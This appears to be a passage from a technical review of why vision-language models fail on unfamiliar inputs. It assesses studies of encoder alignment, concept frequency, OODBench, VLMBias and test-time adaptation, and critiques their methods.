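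For each model, the researchers measured how similarly the encoder and the language model arrange the same image-text pairs, then compared this alignment with scores on four tests where VLMs tend to fail. Winoground requires matching images with captions that have similar syntax but different meanings, and VLMBlind contains simple geometric tasks such as following a line on a subway map. MMVP uses pairs of images that CLIP hardly distinguishes, and VLMBias asks for counts in altered pictures. Models with better alignment tended to score higher on all four. The correlation was close to zero on OmniSpatial and on Bongard, a set of visual puzzles about groups of shapes.

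The researchers take the contrast as evidence that alignment does more than indicate a generally good encoder, because a generally good encoder should help on every test. The contrast could also arise if all 37 models score close to guessing on Bongard and OmniSpatial, which would leave little variation for alignment to predict. This is plausible for OmniSpatial, where even Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored little higher than GPT-4 Turbo did without the images.

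The choice of encoders could also produce the correlation on the other four tests. Many of the 26 fine-tuned versions were tuned for narrow jobs such as detecting watermarks, closed eyes or faked photographs. Narrow tuning can damage an encoder's other abilities, as it did to CLIP in the earlier experiments on digits, and that might lower both its alignment and its usefulness to LLaVA. CLIP and SigLIP, by contrast, were trained on huge and varied web collections as well as on text. The 37 points are therefore less independent than they seem.

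The main gap in the argument, which Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge, is that they didn't improve a model's alignment and then check whether its failures decreased. Alignment may therefore be one cause among several or only a sign of something else. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, an abstract that makes much the same argument, adds that neither reasoning nor examples in the prompt reduce the failures. This looks too pessimistic as a general claim about VLMs, because GPT-6 Astra has caught up with people on flat spatial questions.

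### Do larger models converge?

If Huh and colleagues are right, the gap that defeated the small generator should close as vision and language models improve. Their main evidence is a score called mutual *k*-nearest neighbours, which Gideoni and colleagues also used for the 37 encoders. For each image-caption pair *i*, it takes the *k* images nearest to the image and the *k* captions nearest to the caption, and calculates the overlap:

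*s*<sub>i</sub> = |*N*<sub>image</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>text</sub>(*i*)| / *k*

If two of the ten nearest neighbours belong to the same pairs in both lists, the score is 0.2. Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10 on 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and found that better language models scored higher when compared with vision models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the match between image and text models depends heavily on using a small collection. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, and it can easily be the same one in both models. With millions, the nearest neighbour in the image model is a car in the same pose, while in the text model it is a caption about the same make of car. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 on the original collection to 0.008 on 15 million pairs. Pairs of models that process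 the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections of this size, so having more candidates doesn't fully explain the drop.

Koepke and colleagues found that the agreement between images and text was stable when *k* grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%. The two kinds of model agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently, which is consistent with LLaVA's striped giraffe.

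Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference. Longer descriptions of ImageNet photographs improved agreement between image and text models, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Agreement was then 51–58% of that between two vision models, by a measure that compares the full ordering of distances. So even captions written to overcome reporting bias might not give images and text the same layout.

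The trend towards convergence has also weakened. Among 55 language models, recent ones that scored better on reasoning and knowledge tests were not correspondingly closer to the vision encoder DINOv2. The trend partly continued when Koepke and colleagues ranked the models by HellaSwag score or by how well they predict text. However, they kept the vision encoder fixed, and Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is about what happens when both vision and language models improve.

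Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions even if two sets of vectors are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairs many times and counting only similarity beyond what shuffled data produces. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared for measures of overall layout, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. They propose that models converge on local neighbourhoods only. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand items is still a coarse measure, so the "local" agreement is about broad categories.

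Gideoni and colleagues say their results disprove a strong version of the hypothesis, in which sufficiently good models of images and text have equivalent representations. Their experiments cover only existing models, so the claim that scale won't help depends on the argument that captions leave out information. A caption that calls a picture "green" doesn't specify the shade, and no adapter can recover it. That is a good reason to doubt full equivalence. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' own argument assumes that events in the world and observations of them correspond one to one, which is not true of captions.

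But the argument doesn't explain why a VLM can't name a zebra. To map a picture to the word "green", an adapter has to discard the shade, not recover it, and discarding information is easy. The held-out experiment gives much better support for the narrower conclusion that today's encoders and language models aren't similar enough for an adapter to fill in missing concepts by itself.

### How accuracy grows with the number of examples

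Many concepts appear in only a few of a model's training pairs. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how a concept's frequency in the training data affects the performance of contrastive models and image generators. "Zero-shot" usually refers to CLIP's ability to classify images without training on the test's categories, and in their title the researchers dispute that those categories are new to it. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each appeared in both the image and the caption of a training pair, using an image-tagging model to identify concepts in the images.

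For all ten CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency *f*:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log *f*

Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in examples. A concept with 1,000 examples then needs 9,000 more to gain 10 points, and another 90,000 to gain 10 more. The pattern held when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also held for models trained entirely on synthetic pairs.

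Over two thirds of the concepts occurred at almost negligible rates relative to the size of the training datasets, and the same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

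Part of that gap may come from difficulty rather than frequency, because a tropical kingbird is harder to tell from similar birds than a pizza is from other food. The curve also shows averages over groups of concepts with similar frequencies, so it predicts results for individual concepts less well. Still, difficulty alone seems unlikely to produce such a regular pattern across so many datasets and tasks.

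A VLM with a CLIP encoder can fail to recognize a rare concept, such as a wormsnake, at either of two stages. CLIP may have been trained on too few image-text pairs to distinguish wormsnakes from other snakes, or the adapter and language model may have been trained on too few examples to connect CLIP's vectors with the name. If the encoder stays frozen, more instruction data can fix the second problem but not the first.

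### New combinations of known objects

No dataset can include examples of every combination of objects. To handle the missing ones, a model needs compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models for this ability on two collections of captioned photographs. For each model, they selected test examples whose objects had all appeared in its training data, but never all together.

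CLIP found the right image for these captions about as often as for captions with familiar combinations. It did slightly worse at finding the right caption for an image. In both cases, they could predict success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies:

*f*<sub>avg</sub> = (*f*<sub>1</sub> · *f*<sub>2</sub> · … · *f*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

If one object occurs 10,000 times and another 100 times, the geometric mean is 1,000. A single rare object lowers the mean a lot, so the researchers recommend balancing how often objects occur rather than collecting every combination.

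This result is encouraging, but the test is easier than it sounds. As Wiedemer and colleagues mention, a photograph of a cup, a plate and a piano counts as new if the three never occurred together in the training data, even if each pair of them did. A model can also often succeed at retrieval by finding pictures of cups and then keeping those with pianos, without representing how the two are arranged. The researchers expect that matching several attributes to several objects may be less predictable.

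Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reach a less hopeful conclusion. They measured how strongly two words go together in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million web images with captions, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>) = log [ *p*(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>) / (*p*(*c*<sub>1</sub>) · *p*(*c*<sub>2</sub>)) ]

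If "cup" and "piano" each occur in 1% of captions, they would occur together in 0.01% by chance. If they occur together in only 0.001%, the PMI is log 0.1, or about −2.3. Because the calculation divides by each word's frequency, a low value indicates an unusual pair, not just rare words.

The researchers then used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with another item, and asked CLIP to name the ImageNet object. In a second test, they pasted a small picture of another item into real ImageNet photographs. They also tested a version of LLaVA-1.5 7B whose CLIP encoder was trained on LAION-400M, calculating PMI from the words in each question and its correct answer. The table gives the correlation between PMI and accuracy, and the difference in accuracy between the 5% of examples with the highest PMI and the 5% with the lowest.

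| Model and test | Correlation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, generated pictures | 0.97 | 14 |
| CLIP, edited photographs | 0.75 | 10 |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 0.70 | 15 |
| LLaVA, open questions from VQAv2 | 0.62 | 15 |
| LLaVA, yes/no questions from VQAv2 | 0.80 | 4 |

Larger encoders helped only slightly. On the generated pictures, the difference was 14.8 points for the smallest CLIP model and 13.4 for the largest. Fine-tuning CLIP on edited photographs reduced the difference on new edited photographs from 10 points to 1, but barely changed it on the generated pictures. Like the spatial training described earlier, it mostly helped with examples like those used in training.

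These results are compatible with those of Wiedemer and colleagues, because CLIP can handle many combinations it has never seen and still do worse on unusual ones. The tasks also differ. When CLIP has to name one object in a picture that contains two, it may choose the other, whereas in retrieval both objects help identify the right answer. Some of the drop in performance on generated pictures could also come from the image generator, which may draw unusual combinations badly, as Qu and Xie acknowledge. This is less of a concern with the edited photographs.

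The LLaVA results are harder to interpret because a high PMI also means that the answer is easy to guess from the question. Qu and Xie attribute the results to biases in the vision encoder, but a language model that has learned to associate coffee with cups will do well on such questions without CLIP. When they swapped in OpenAI's CLIP, which had different training data, the correlations hardly changed, as we would expect if much of the effect came from the language prior. Repeating the questions with a blank image would help to separate the effect of the language prior from that of the vision encoder.

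Among VQAv2 questions whose correct answer is "yes", LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in the question commonly occur together. Familiar combinations seem to raise accuracy partly because the language prior makes "yes" more likely. This would hurt accuracy when a question names two things that usually go together but only one of them is in the picture.

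## Familiar objects in unfamiliar scenes

Qu and Xie could calculate how unusual a pair of objects was because LAION-400M is public, but the training data of most current VLMs isn't. That data is also so vast that it must include almost any everyday object. A researcher who photographs a toaster in a bathtub therefore can't prove that a model never trained on a similar picture. Researchers can instead use other models to select photographs in which an object seems poorly connected to the scene, or create pictures that almost certainly didn't exist before, such as one of a chicken with three legs.

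### How OODBench decides that a scene is new

Older tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs used categories that were missing from the training set. Lin and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for VLMs, because nobody can list the categories that billions of web images cover. Their benchmark, OODBench, instead uses objects from common categories, and an object counts as OOD only in a particular picture.

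An object qualifies if it is unrelated to the picture's main subject, like a cup at the edge of a photograph of a football match, or if it appears in an unusual form, like a bicycle bent out of shape. The reasoning is that reporting bias applies to whole objects, since training texts mostly describe the main subject in its normal form, and a model therefore gets little practice at connecting words with anything else.

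To find such cases automatically, the researchers use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Qu and Xie calculated for pairs of words. Here it links an image *x* and a category *c*, and it is high if the category is much more likely with this image than in general. Nobody knows these probabilities, but the score of a contrastive model can stand in for them. In training, the model has to pick an image's true text out of many candidates. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a candidate is the true one is proportional to *p*(*c* | *x*)/*p*(*c*), whose logarithm is the PMI, so the score of a perfectly trained model must be

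*S*(*x*, *c*) = *τ* · PMI(*x*, *c*) + *b*(*x*)

where *τ* is a constant and *b*(*x*) depends only on the image. For any one image, the scores therefore rank the categories in the same order as PMI does. Real models only approximate this.

Lin and colleagues took photographs with labelled objects from COCO and LVIS, which show everyday scenes, and from nuScenes and Cityscapes, which show streets from a moving car. They scored each object with two models, CLIP and BLIP-2. The score test flags an object if *S* is below 0.05, and the rank test flags it if another category scores higher. An object is a simple case if only one model flags it and a hard case if both do. The researchers inspected samples by hand and kept about 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard questions.

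The paper defines the rank test far too broadly. If a photograph shows a cup and a plate on a kitchen table, only one of them can have the highest score, and the other fails the test, however ordinary the scene. If CLIP and BLIP-2 both score the plate higher, the cup becomes a hard OOD case.

The actual procedure may be stricter than the published formula. If ranking below another category were enough to flag an object, the score threshold should hardly matter, but lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 in one experiment reduced the number of hard questions from 9,882 to 4,274.

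### What the models miss

OODBench has two questions about each object, such as "Does this image contain a cup?" and "Does this image not contain a cup?" The object is always in the image, so the correct answers are "yes" and "no", and guessing gives 50%. Recall measures how often a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image contains the object. The table gives results in per cent for six of the ten models. In-distribution (ID) cases are those that neither scoring model flagged.

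| Model | Accuracy, ID | Accuracy, simple | Accuracy, hard | Recall, ID | Recall, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 | 93.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 | 94.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 88.3 | 49.6 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 93.1 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 | 95.7 | 71.0 |

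(The paper prints precision and recall the wrong way round for Qwen2.5-VL, since only the reverse order fits its accuracy. The table above corrects this.)

All ten models score 22 to 33 points lower on hard cases than on in-distribution ones, and GPT-4o's score falls by nearly 27. Qwen2.5-VL does slightly better on hard cases than on simple ones, an exception to the steady decline that Lin and colleagues describe. They stress the fall in recall because a driving system that misses a pedestrian is more dangerous than one that brakes unnecessarily.

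The answers to the two questions show that overlooking objects can't fully explain the models' errors. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy and recall imply that on hard cases it correctly answers "no" to the second question 85.0% of the time, almost the same as on ID ones. But it also answers "no" to the first question 58.5% of the time, so it must have contradicted itself by answering "no" to both for at least 43% of the objects. A model that understood the questions but missed the cup would have answered "no" and then "yes". Part of the drop must therefore come from a tendency to answer "no" when the evidence is weak, or from trouble with the word "not".

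A second set of questions covers whether an object is present, how many there are, and whether one category outnumbers another. GPT-4o's accuracy at detecting objects falls from 94.8% on ID cases to 76.4% on hard ones, and its accuracy at counting falls from 48.3% to 36.0%. Even on ID cases, GPT-4o is about 47 points less accurate at counting than at detection, a much larger gap than the 12-point drop in counting accuracy from ID to hard cases.

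### When step-by-step answers make things worse

Lin and colleagues repeated their test with chain-of-thought prompting, instructing the models to write out a step-by-step breakdown of the information before answering. On hard cases, accuracy rose by 9 to 10 points for Gemini, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5. It changed by less than 2 points for LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL and fell for the other four models, including GPT-4o.

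Several models lost more accuracy on in-distribution cases than on unfamiliar ones. On the in-distribution cases, LLaVA-NeXT fell from 84.8% to 65.0%, Llama-3.2-Vision from 92.7% to 74.5% and GPT-4o from 92.0% to 78.1%. Unfamiliarity therefore can't be the main cause of the losses, though the researchers suggest that reasoning about unfamiliar data can reinforce a false starting assumption.

The scoring is a more likely explanation. The researchers searched each reply for the word "yes" or "no", which works for short answers. But a longer reply might include "there is no plate" before correctly reporting a cup, and the search could count it as a "no". Unlike current frontier models, the ten models also weren't trained to reason at length, so the test is a poor guide to how much reasoning helps today.

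### New or merely difficult?

A bigger doubt about OODBench is that its hard cases may not be new to the models. CLIP gives the whole picture a single score, so a cup that fills 1% of it will probably score low even if the training set has many pictures of small cups on tables. A VLM may miss the cup for the same reason, especially LLaVA-NeXT, whose encoder comes from CLIP. The results would then show only that objects hard for one model are hard for others.

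The choice of two scoring models adds to this doubt. Lin and colleagues tried one to four models and found that VLMs generally did worst on the cases selected using two, so they concluded that two models come closest to the VLMs' true OOD data. That reasoning is circular if novelty is supposed to explain low accuracy, because it uses low accuracy to identify what is novel.

The researchers defend their selection by comparing it with ordinary hard examples. They ran YOLOv8, an object detector, on COCO photographs and kept the detections it was least confident about. Nine VLMs lost an average of about 19 points of accuracy on each set, but different models struggled on each. LLaVA-NeXT lost 33 points on the detector's hard examples and 15 on OODBench's, while Gemini lost 6 on the detector's and 25 on OODBench's. Only 206 of OODBench's 5,079 hard COCO cases, or about 4%, were also among the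 detector's.

These results show that the two sets differ, but an object can be hard to recognize for different reasons. A detector that searches a picture region by region may easily find a small cup even if the cup barely affects CLIP's score for the whole image. The published procedure also ranks the detector's predictions without checking them against the correct labels, so some of its "hard examples" may be objects that aren't there. A better control would compare ID and OOD objects of the same size and visibility.

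Lin and colleagues have better evidence from published training data. They applied their selection rule to COCO's training images, then searched the texts that 50 open VLMs had trained on for mentions of the flagged objects. For 49 of the models, they could be reasonably confident that the training texts mentioned at most 5% of these objects. They could be as confident of a 2% limit for only 27 models. Many of the models trained on the photograph with the cup at its edge, but not on any text that connected the cup with that photograph.

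This supports the idea that such objects get little attention in training. But a model could have learned about small cups from other pictures, and the argument is incomplete without the same figure for ID objects. The researchers also infer that at least 89% of similar models would meet the 5% limit. That calculation treats the 50 models as independent, although they come from about a dozen families whose members share much of their data.

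Altering a photograph makes it easier to isolate one kind of change. Rotation, for example, leaves an object's size and surroundings unchanged. In the tests by Schmalfuss and colleagues, rotating the images lowered accuracy only slightly, less than brightening them did. This doesn't show that models can handle new viewpoints, because a rotated photograph still shows all of an object's features, while a photograph from an unusual viewpoint may hide some of them. A camera directly above a cup, for instance, can't capture its shape from the side.

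### The chicken with three legs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, avoid the question of what was in the training data by making pictures that contradict common knowledge. Their benchmark, VLMBias, is one of the tests that Gideoni and colleagues used to compare encoders. An image generator drew 91 well-known animals and then added a leg to each, producing 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. People rejected any picture whose extra leg wasn't clear. The researchers altered logos in a similar way and used code to draw flags, boards and other abstract images. The benchmark has 1,392 images, counting each picture at three sizes.

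The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier benchmarks often put the false expectation into the question, so a wrong answer might have come from the wording. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. The table gives their average accuracy on the test images, in per cent.

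| Subject | Alteration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 |
| Game boards | A row or column more or fewer | 2.3 |
| Logos | An extra element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1 |
| Flags | A star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 |
| Chess pieces | A piece removed or replaced | 26.3 |
| Optical illusions | Half changed so that the well-known answer is wrong | 50.9 |

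The models' overall average accuracy is 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers match the familiar fact instead of the picture. Without the illusions, which have yes-or-no answers and include unaltered versions, the average would be about 11%. On the illusions, the models average 78.0% on the originals and 23.7% on the altered versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the exception, scoring 42.7% on the originals and 65.9% on the altered versions.

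A model can recognise a puma and answer "four" without counting its legs, so the perfect scores on normal animals don't prove that the models can count. But poor counting alone would produce a mixture of wrong numbers, and 94% of the wrong answers about animals are the normal number of legs. The models also do badly when they don't have to count. Asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" and similar questions about the other subjects, they are always right about the originals but right about only 25.1% of the altered versions, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

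People working under a time limit scored about 45% to 96%, well above the models' average. They can count the animals' legs almost perfectly after seeing a picture for two seconds, so the models' failure to count them isn't due to unclear pictures.

### What triggers the familiar answer

To find out why the models default to the familiar answer, Vo and colleagues removed the background or changed it beyond recognition. For a photograph of a car, this could leave only the logo. Average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%.

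Accuracy improved, but answers that were neither correct nor the familiar number also rose, from about 7% to 27%. Familiar answers fell by roughly 41 points, while correct answers rose by only about half as much. The familiar answers had evidently hidden a weakness at counting.

Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. This suggests that knowledge linked to the name is part of the problem. It can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed on the patterned grids, which the researchers invented. The number of dots or strokes per cell in these grids follows a regular pattern that one cell breaks, and more than half of the models' wrong answers gave the number that would fit the pattern. The models' expectations can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from the training data.

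Falling back on an expectation isn't always a mistake. If a table hides one of a dog's legs, "four" is the best answer to how many legs the dog has, although only three are visible. Probability theory describes how a model should combine an expectation with the evidence in an image:

*P*(5 legs | image) / *P*(4 legs | image) = [*P*(image | 5 legs) / *P*(image | 4 legs)] × [*P*(5 legs) / *P*(4 legs)]

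Suppose, with invented numbers, that one dog in a million has five legs, and that a particular picture is a thousand times more likely if the dog has five legs than if it has four. The dog is still a thousand times more likely to have four legs than five. This reasoning works on ordinary photographs, where an apparent fifth leg is usually a tail or part of another dog. Ignoring a fifth leg therefore barely raises the training loss of a model trained on normal animals. In VLMBias, however, every mammal has five legs, so the same reasoning gives the wrong answer almost every time.

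On a subset of the questions, the models' accuracy rises with the number of reasoning tokens to about 40%, then declines. Vo and colleagues call the decline overthinking, but models may reason longer about harder questions, which they get wrong more often. The models also often answer too quickly. In this analysis, o3 used no reasoning tokens 36.1% of the time. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging images, it used them on fewer than 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%.

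### Does the model miss the evidence or override it?

A model that calls a blue banana yellow may have failed to detect the blue, or may have detected it and still answered "yellow". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, whose paraphrase test used such pictures, looked for the cause in ten open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour and compared the last layer's scores for the words naming the pictured colour and the usual one.

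These models follow the image far more often than those in VLMBias. InternVL2 8B gives the colour in the picture in 58% of cases, Qwen2-VL 7B in 75%, LLaVA-1.5 7B in 91% and LLaVA-OneVision in 96%. Larger versions mostly do better, with 87% for InternVL2 26B and 96% for Qwen2-VL 72B. A changed colour usually covers most of the object and doesn't require counting, so it is much stronger evidence against the familiar answer than a single extra leg or stripe.

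The researchers also applied the model's final readout to its earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which colour the model would favour if processing stopped there. On average, the colour in the picture began to score higher than the object's usual colour between 36% and 71% of the way through, depending on the model. Reaching this point early didn't guarantee a high success rate. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2 8B reached it at similar depths, 60% and 66%, but had the highest and lowest success rates, respectively.

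To test whether failures begin with weak evidence, the researchers ran each model on the blue banana and on the original yellow one, and measured the distance between the internal vectors:

*d* = ‖*h*<sub>blue</sub> − *h*<sub>yellow</sub>‖

They did this at a layer before the one where the image's colour normally becomes the leading answer. If the model had missed the blue, *d* should be smaller when it answers "yellow". Across the ten models, the average *d* in successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average in failures. The difference wasn't statistically significant in six models, and in three others *d* was significantly larger in failures. Only LLaVA-1.5 7B had a significantly smaller *d* in failures, so missing the colour may explain some of its errors.

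Similarly, a simple classifier trained on the internal vectors could already detect the altered colour a tenth of the way through each of the seven smaller models, and its average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between the models' successes and failures. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models register the colour equally well in both cases, and fail because of how they weigh it against the language prior.

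This interpretation is reasonable, but a large distance shows only that the blue and yellow bananas produce different vectors, not that the difference represents "blue". Recolouring may also change the texture or shading, which the classifier could rely on. The researchers acknowledge that classifiers trained on labels for specific colours would be a better test.

Vo and colleagues similarly found that a linear classifier using the output of VLMs' vision encoders identified the number of legs on an animal with 95.3% accuracy. The classifier may have partly relied on traces left by the image editor, which had added a leg to every altered animal. Researchers can't examine the encoders of commercial models such as GPT-4.1 this way, so the result is only indirect evidence about them.

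Another finding by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues is close to circular. Across the seven smaller models, the success rate had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap between the two colour words' scores in the last layer, but only 0.20 with the distance *d*. A success is defined as the image's colour having the higher score in that layer, so models with a larger average gap in favour of that colour will almost inevitably succeed more often.

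The study also used causal patching, the method Salazar and colleagues used to trace information about position. While a model processed the blue banana, the researchers replaced its internal vectors at one layer with those it had produced for the yellow one. This changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the colour in the image to the object's usual colour. Replacing only the image tokens' vectors had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only the text tokens' vectors changed at most 2% of the answers. At that layer, the colour therefore seems to affect the answer mainly through the image tokens, and the last token's vector alone has little influence.

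However, patching doesn't demonstrate an override. After the swap, the model is in effect processing a yellow banana, so "yellow" is the correct answer. The new vectors and the language prior both favour "yellow", so there was no reason for any answer to change in the opposite direction, and the researchers point out that none did. To study the override, they would need to start with the cases where the model wrongly answers "yellow" and find which internal change makes it answer "blue".

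The colour results suggest, though not conclusively, that most of the models see the colour but override it with what they expect. With small details, models may also miss the evidence. The five models in VLMBias get 17.6% of the altered shoe logos right but only 0.4% of the car logos, which take up much less of the picture. Stronger visual evidence should help in both situations, but if a model has missed the logo, enlarging it can help more than telling the model to trust the picture. Vo and colleagues found that asking models to check their answers or rely only on the image barely improved accuracy.

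### Do newer models follow the picture?

Vo and colleagues report similarly poor and biased results for GPT-5 and Grok-4. Size alone doesn't seem to help either, since the larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL tended to do worse than the smaller ones. But Molmo 72B and the much smaller Moondream 2B, whose developers trained them explicitly to count, average 36.0%, about twice the score of the five commercial models. Training on counting seems to matter more than general capability, although even these two models get most answers wrong on average.

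These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier and shouldn't be applied to a 2026 model without a new test. GPT-6 Astra's score on ordinary counting benchmarks can't replace that test, because a model's expectations about familiar objects tend to help it on ordinary pictures and hurt it only on altered ones. The VLMBias images are also public, so a newer model may have trained on them. To find out whether it answers from what the picture shows, researchers would need to alter subjects that VLMBias doesn't include and test the model on the original and altered versions of each.

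## What helps at inference time and in training

To handle inputs unlike a VLM's training data, developers can change what they give the model, update it as new images arrive, train it differently beforehand, or let it decline to answer. No single fix works for every mismatch. If the vision encoder has dropped a detail, a better prompt can't restore it, and a model that hasn't learned what "left" means won't learn it from a sharper picture.

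### Changing the prompt or the picture

One easy fix is to put worked examples in the prompt. Before asking about the kitchen table, a user could include three other photographs, each with the question "Which object is on the left?" and the correct answer. Researchers call this in-context learning because it changes only the context, not the model's weights.

Worked examples show the form of answer the user wants and can clarify unusual wording. They are less likely to supply a missing skill. Even trained prompt vectors barely helped in Fu and colleagues' tests, and *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* reports no benefit from examples in the prompt. Examples also lengthen the prompt moderately. If a photograph takes up 400 vectors, three examples add 1,200. A prompt with several photographs is also unlike the training data of LLaVA-1.5, which trained on one image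 at a time.

Longer reasoning suits questions that break down into steps, such as finding the cup, finding the plate and comparing their positions. In *Promptception*, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning clearly helped GPT-4o. But the reasoning can only use what the model extracts from the image. On OODBench, the same kind of prompt lowered several models' scores, though faulty scoring may explain much of the drop. Step-by-step reasoning also makes replies longer and slower.

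Cropping tools help when the relevant object is small. Suppose a cup fills a 28-by-28-pixel square in a 560-by-560 photograph. With the adapter described at the start, the language model receives about one vector for the cup. If a tool crops a 140-by-140 square around the cup and enlarges it to 560 by 560, the model receives about 16 vectors for it. Cropping helps most when the original photograph has a higher resolution than the version the model first received, because enlarging alone adds no detail.

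A crop can also remove what the question is about, such as the plate beside a cup. Cropping helps only if the model uses the tool on the right region. In the VLMBias experiments, removing the background helped a lot, but o4-mini seldom used its own cropping tools and gained little from them.

### Training on the test image

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model, or information stored alongside it, to the test images without access to correct answers. Rajaneesh, Zollo and Zemel (2025) applied it to generative VLMs in *Test-Time Warmup for Multimodal Large Language Models*. For each test image, the model writes ten responses to each of ten general prompts, such as "What is happening in this image?", and CLIP selects the response to each prompt that best matches the image. The researchers train the adapter and the language model on the ten selected responses for two passes, ask the real question,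 and then restore the original weights.

Each image thus requires 100 generated descriptions and four weight updates before the model answers. The researchers acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation. They also tested a version that needs less, which puts the selected descriptions in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-Vision 11B in per cent, on 500 images per test.

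| Test | Unchanged | Descriptions in the prompt | Training on the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 44.6 | 44.6 | 46.4 |
| VQA-Rad (medical scans) | 49.2 | 48.6 | 51.8 |
| GQA (relations and attributes in photographs) | 61.2 | 62.8 | 62.2 |
| VQAv2 (general questions about photographs) | 73.6 | 72.3 | 73.8 |

The paper's headline gains of 4.03% on MMMU and 5.28% on VQA-Rad are relative. The absolute gains are 1.8 and 2.6 points, or 9 and 13 questions out of 500. On Qwen-VL-Chat and Gemma 12B, the method changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

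Rajaneesh and colleagues suggest that descriptions in the prompt are enough for natural photographs, which are familiar to the model, while charts and scans need the weight updates. VQAv2 doesn't fit this explanation, because it also uses natural photographs, yet the descriptions lowered the model's score on it by 1.3 points.

The gain on medical scans seems to depend on using BiomedCLIP, a separate contrastive model for medical images, to select the training descriptions. Training on one unselected description per prompt gave 48.8% accuracy, slightly below the unchanged model's. Training on the descriptions BiomedCLIP scored lowest gave 49.6%. The lowest-scoring descriptions shouldn't beat unselected ones, so differences of about a percentage point are probably noise.

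The method seems poorly suited to teaching a model to tell left from right, because the model trains on its own descriptions, which are likely to omit position as captions do, and CLIP is poor at evaluating spatial words. Rajaneesh and colleagues tried prompts built from templates such as "Is object A left of object B?", but found little benefit on their tests.

Updating the weights can work much better if the test input includes correct answers, which an ordinary photograph does not. Each puzzle in ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, comes with solved examples, and the paper cites a sixfold improvement from training on each puzzle before solving it.

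### Adaptation that makes CLIP overconfident

A larger body of work applies test-time adaptation to contrastive models. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) surveys methods that use a single batch of unlabelled test data, and one of its main categories is entropy minimisation. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), an early example, creates altered versions of the test image and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts the vectors of the text prompt, such as "a photo of a", to reduce the entropy of the average prediction:

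*H* = −Σ<sub>c</sub> *p̄*(*c*) log *p̄*(*c*)

where *p̄*(*c*) is the average probability of category *c* over the selected versions. Suppose CLIP gives "cup" a probability of 0.6 and "plate" 0.4, so the entropy is 0.67. Raising "cup" to 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33. Lowering "cup" to 0.1 and raising "plate" to 0.9 has exactly the same effect, so nothing in the formula favours the correct answer. The method works only if the altered versions already point towards it.

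To compare 15 such methods under equal conditions, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, measured both accuracy and calibration. A model is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The expected calibration error divides the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

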